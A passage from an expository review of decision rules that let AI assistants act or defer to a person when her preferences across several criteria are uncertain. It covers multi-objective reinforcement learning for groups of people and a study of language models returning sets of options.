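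For weights from 0.45 to 0.60, only C remains, so the system can choose it. For weights from 0.28 to 0.70, maximality leaves A, B, C and E, so the system should not choose alone. This rule is more cautious than comparing averages. With σ = 1, a system that used the average gain would replace B with C without asking, although C is worse than B at every weight below 0.4.

Maximality and E-admissibility always lead the system to act in the same cases. If only one option is ever best, it beats every other option at every compatible weight, so maximality rejects the others too. The choice between the two rules therefore affects only which options the person sees when the system defers. Interval dominance can make the system ask unnecessary questions. For weights from 0.41 to 0.66, for example, C is always best, but interval dominance also keeps A and F.

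If several options remain because the person's criteria conflict, asking her another question will not help. The system should then offer her the list or apply a second rule that she has approved in advance.

Even when only one option survives, acting on it is not always safe, because the formula may be wrong, as it was for the person who valued balance. Occasionally asking for confirmation of an apparently settled choice would help catch such errors.

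### Would a system with many criteria always defer?

Critics could object that the more criteria there are, the less often one option beats another on all of them. Suppose the differences between two options are independent across ten criteria and equally likely to go either way. With no information about the weights, a system can rule out one option only if the other beats it on every criterion, which happens in one case out of 512. Benavoli and colleagues also expect more frequent deferral with several utilities, because a vector of utilities is harder to estimate than a single one.

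Deferring may also achieve little. If the earlier example had ten utilities instead of two, the person would accept the proposal only 18% of the time, and the average gain on each utility would fall from 0.91 to 0.23.

The width of the compatible set matters more than the number of criteria. Suppose the person says that each of the ten weights is at least 0.09. Because the weights add up to one, none can exceed 0.19. If the score differences are normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread, about 63% of pairs now have a clear winner, so the system can act on most pairs even though she has not stated any exact weight.

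This reply fails if she cannot narrow the weights. A system that hands nearly every decision back to her is then of little use as an assistant, though it may still help by removing bad options.

### The burden of being asked

People may also tire of questions and start to approve proposals without reading them. Benavoli and colleagues do not study fatigue, but they do consider a penalty for each message, in which case an uncertain system defers only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. If B is the status quo and the person makes no mistakes, deferring about A gains 0.38 more than doing nothing, which is the best alternative, and deferring about C gains 0.09 more than acting. With a penalty of 0.2, the system should ask about A and adopt C without asking.

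If there is any penalty on messages, a system that has no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values her supervision of the system should not penalise messages. But if the system ignores the burden of answering questions, it will ask about trivial choices. It seems better to count that burden and let her name the decisions she always wants to make herself.

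Asking a question now can also make later ones unnecessary, because the same weights apply to many choices. When the range for w is 0.28 to 0.70, only two of the fifteen pairs among the six options have a fixed order. Narrowing the range to between 0.45 and 0.60 fixes the order of ten pairs. Choosing questions that reduce regret also helps avoid later questions.

These replies do not fully answer the objection. The model assumes that every message of a given length is equally burdensome and that the person's error stays constant, but a tired person may find each question more burdensome and answer it less carefully. More errors make deferring less valuable, as the table for B and C shows. Measuring the effect of fatigue would require an experiment in which people use such a system for some time.

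### From single choices to policies

A system that acts repeatedly needs a policy, which specifies what to do in every situation. Each policy has an expected total score on each criterion, so a set-valued rule can apply to policies as it does to any other options. Drago and colleagues describe the usual goal of multi-objective reinforcement learning as finding the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A convex coverage set can be smaller, because it needs only one best policy for each possible set of weights on the criteria.

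When nothing is known about the weights, the Pareto front corresponds to maximality and the coverage set corresponds to E-admissibility, apart from ties. If the six options were policies, all six would be on the Pareto front, but the coverage set would contain only A, B, C and F.

One argument against keeping E is that a mixture of B and C beats it on both criteria. This argument is often stronger for policies, because a system can alternate between B and C across occasions.

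If all the surviving policies prescribe the same action in the present situation, a system can take that action without choosing between them yet. It can ask only when they prescribe different actions, so it may need fewer questions than the number of surviving policies suggests.

### Learning policies for groups of people

When a system serves many people, learning a separate policy for each may require too much data, while a single policy ignores their differences. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) instead divides people into a few groups. It assumes that people largely agree on what each value means, such as which driving counts as safe, but weight the values differently. The method learns one score for each value, and a set of weights and a policy for each group.

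Each simulated person compares pairs of recorded behaviours, both overall and on each value. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Try out the current policies and ask some of the people to compare the resulting behaviours.
2. Assign each person to the group whose weights best reproduce her overall comparisons.
3. Update the scores and the group weights, then improve the policies.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used two simulated environments. In one, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination against pedestrian safety and comfort. They compared their method with that of Ni Mu and colleagues, which elicits preferences under specified weights, and averaged the results over ten runs.

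| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of weights among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Comparisons reproduced, new method | 97% | 91% |
| Comparisons reproduced, Mu's method | 92% | 89% |
| Largest loss from group policies, new method | 0.17 | 1.52 |
| Largest loss from group policies, Mu's method | 1.24 | 1.78 |

The loss is how much less value the learnt policies achieve than policies trained on the true scores. The new method was clearly better in the firefighter environment, but in the car environment the difference in losses was much smaller than the variation between runs. Only 47% of the group policies in the firefighter environment were exactly on the true Pareto front, though most came close. Some groups with different weights ended up with the same policy.

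A third method shows that predicting people's answers well is not enough to justify acting on the learnt preferences. It learnt the scores and groups from a fixed set of comparisons and only then trained the policies. In the firefighter environment, it reproduced 92% of comparisons, about as many as Mu's method, but its policies lost up to 47 units of value. The learnt scores worked on the recorded behaviours but not on the new ones the policies produced. Asking people about the policies' own behaviour, as the new method does, can reveal this problem.

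The new method never defers. It gives each person her group's policy, even if her own weights differ. A more cautious system could treat the groups' weights as the compatible set for a newcomer and act without asking her only where the groups' policies agree. All the people in these tests were simulated and answered from known weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had tested an earlier version on real-world data, but only for single choices, not policies.

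### Language models that return several items

A language model can also return a set of options. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring Their Alignment* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) studies a car's voice assistant that reminds the driver what to pack. If it is raining at the destination, an umbrella and a raincoat may be equally useful, and both are more useful than a laptop.

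The study covers 40 objects and 23 contexts, such as destinations and weather conditions. It uses three models from 2023: GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The main method queries the model on every pair of objects in both orders, which requires 1,560 queries per context. An object gets one point for each object it beats and half a point for each tie, and the assistant returns the objects with the highest score. With GPT-4, this method reproduced 85% of the strict preferences of a "model user".

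An alternative method groups objects together when the model's answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With GPT-4, it reproduced only 14% of the strict preferences because it declared most objects equally good. But it did best on a second measure, which penalises a missed preference half as much as a reversed one. With Llama 2, it put all the objects into a single group in almost every context and still beat the main method on this measure. A set-valued system can therefore score well while giving the user almost no guidance, so researchers should also report how many options it returns.

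Karnysheva and colleagues assume complete preferences, so objects in the same group are equally good and the assistant can pick any of them without asking. That would not be safe if the objects were incomparable. The method also records a tie when reversing the order of the two objects changes the model's answer, so a tie may reflect the model's inconsistency rather than the driver's indifference.

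The study used real language models but describes no human participants, and it took the model user's preferences as the standard. Like the deferral and group-policy experiments, it does not show whether people would be satisfied with the system's choices or would prefer to choose from a list.
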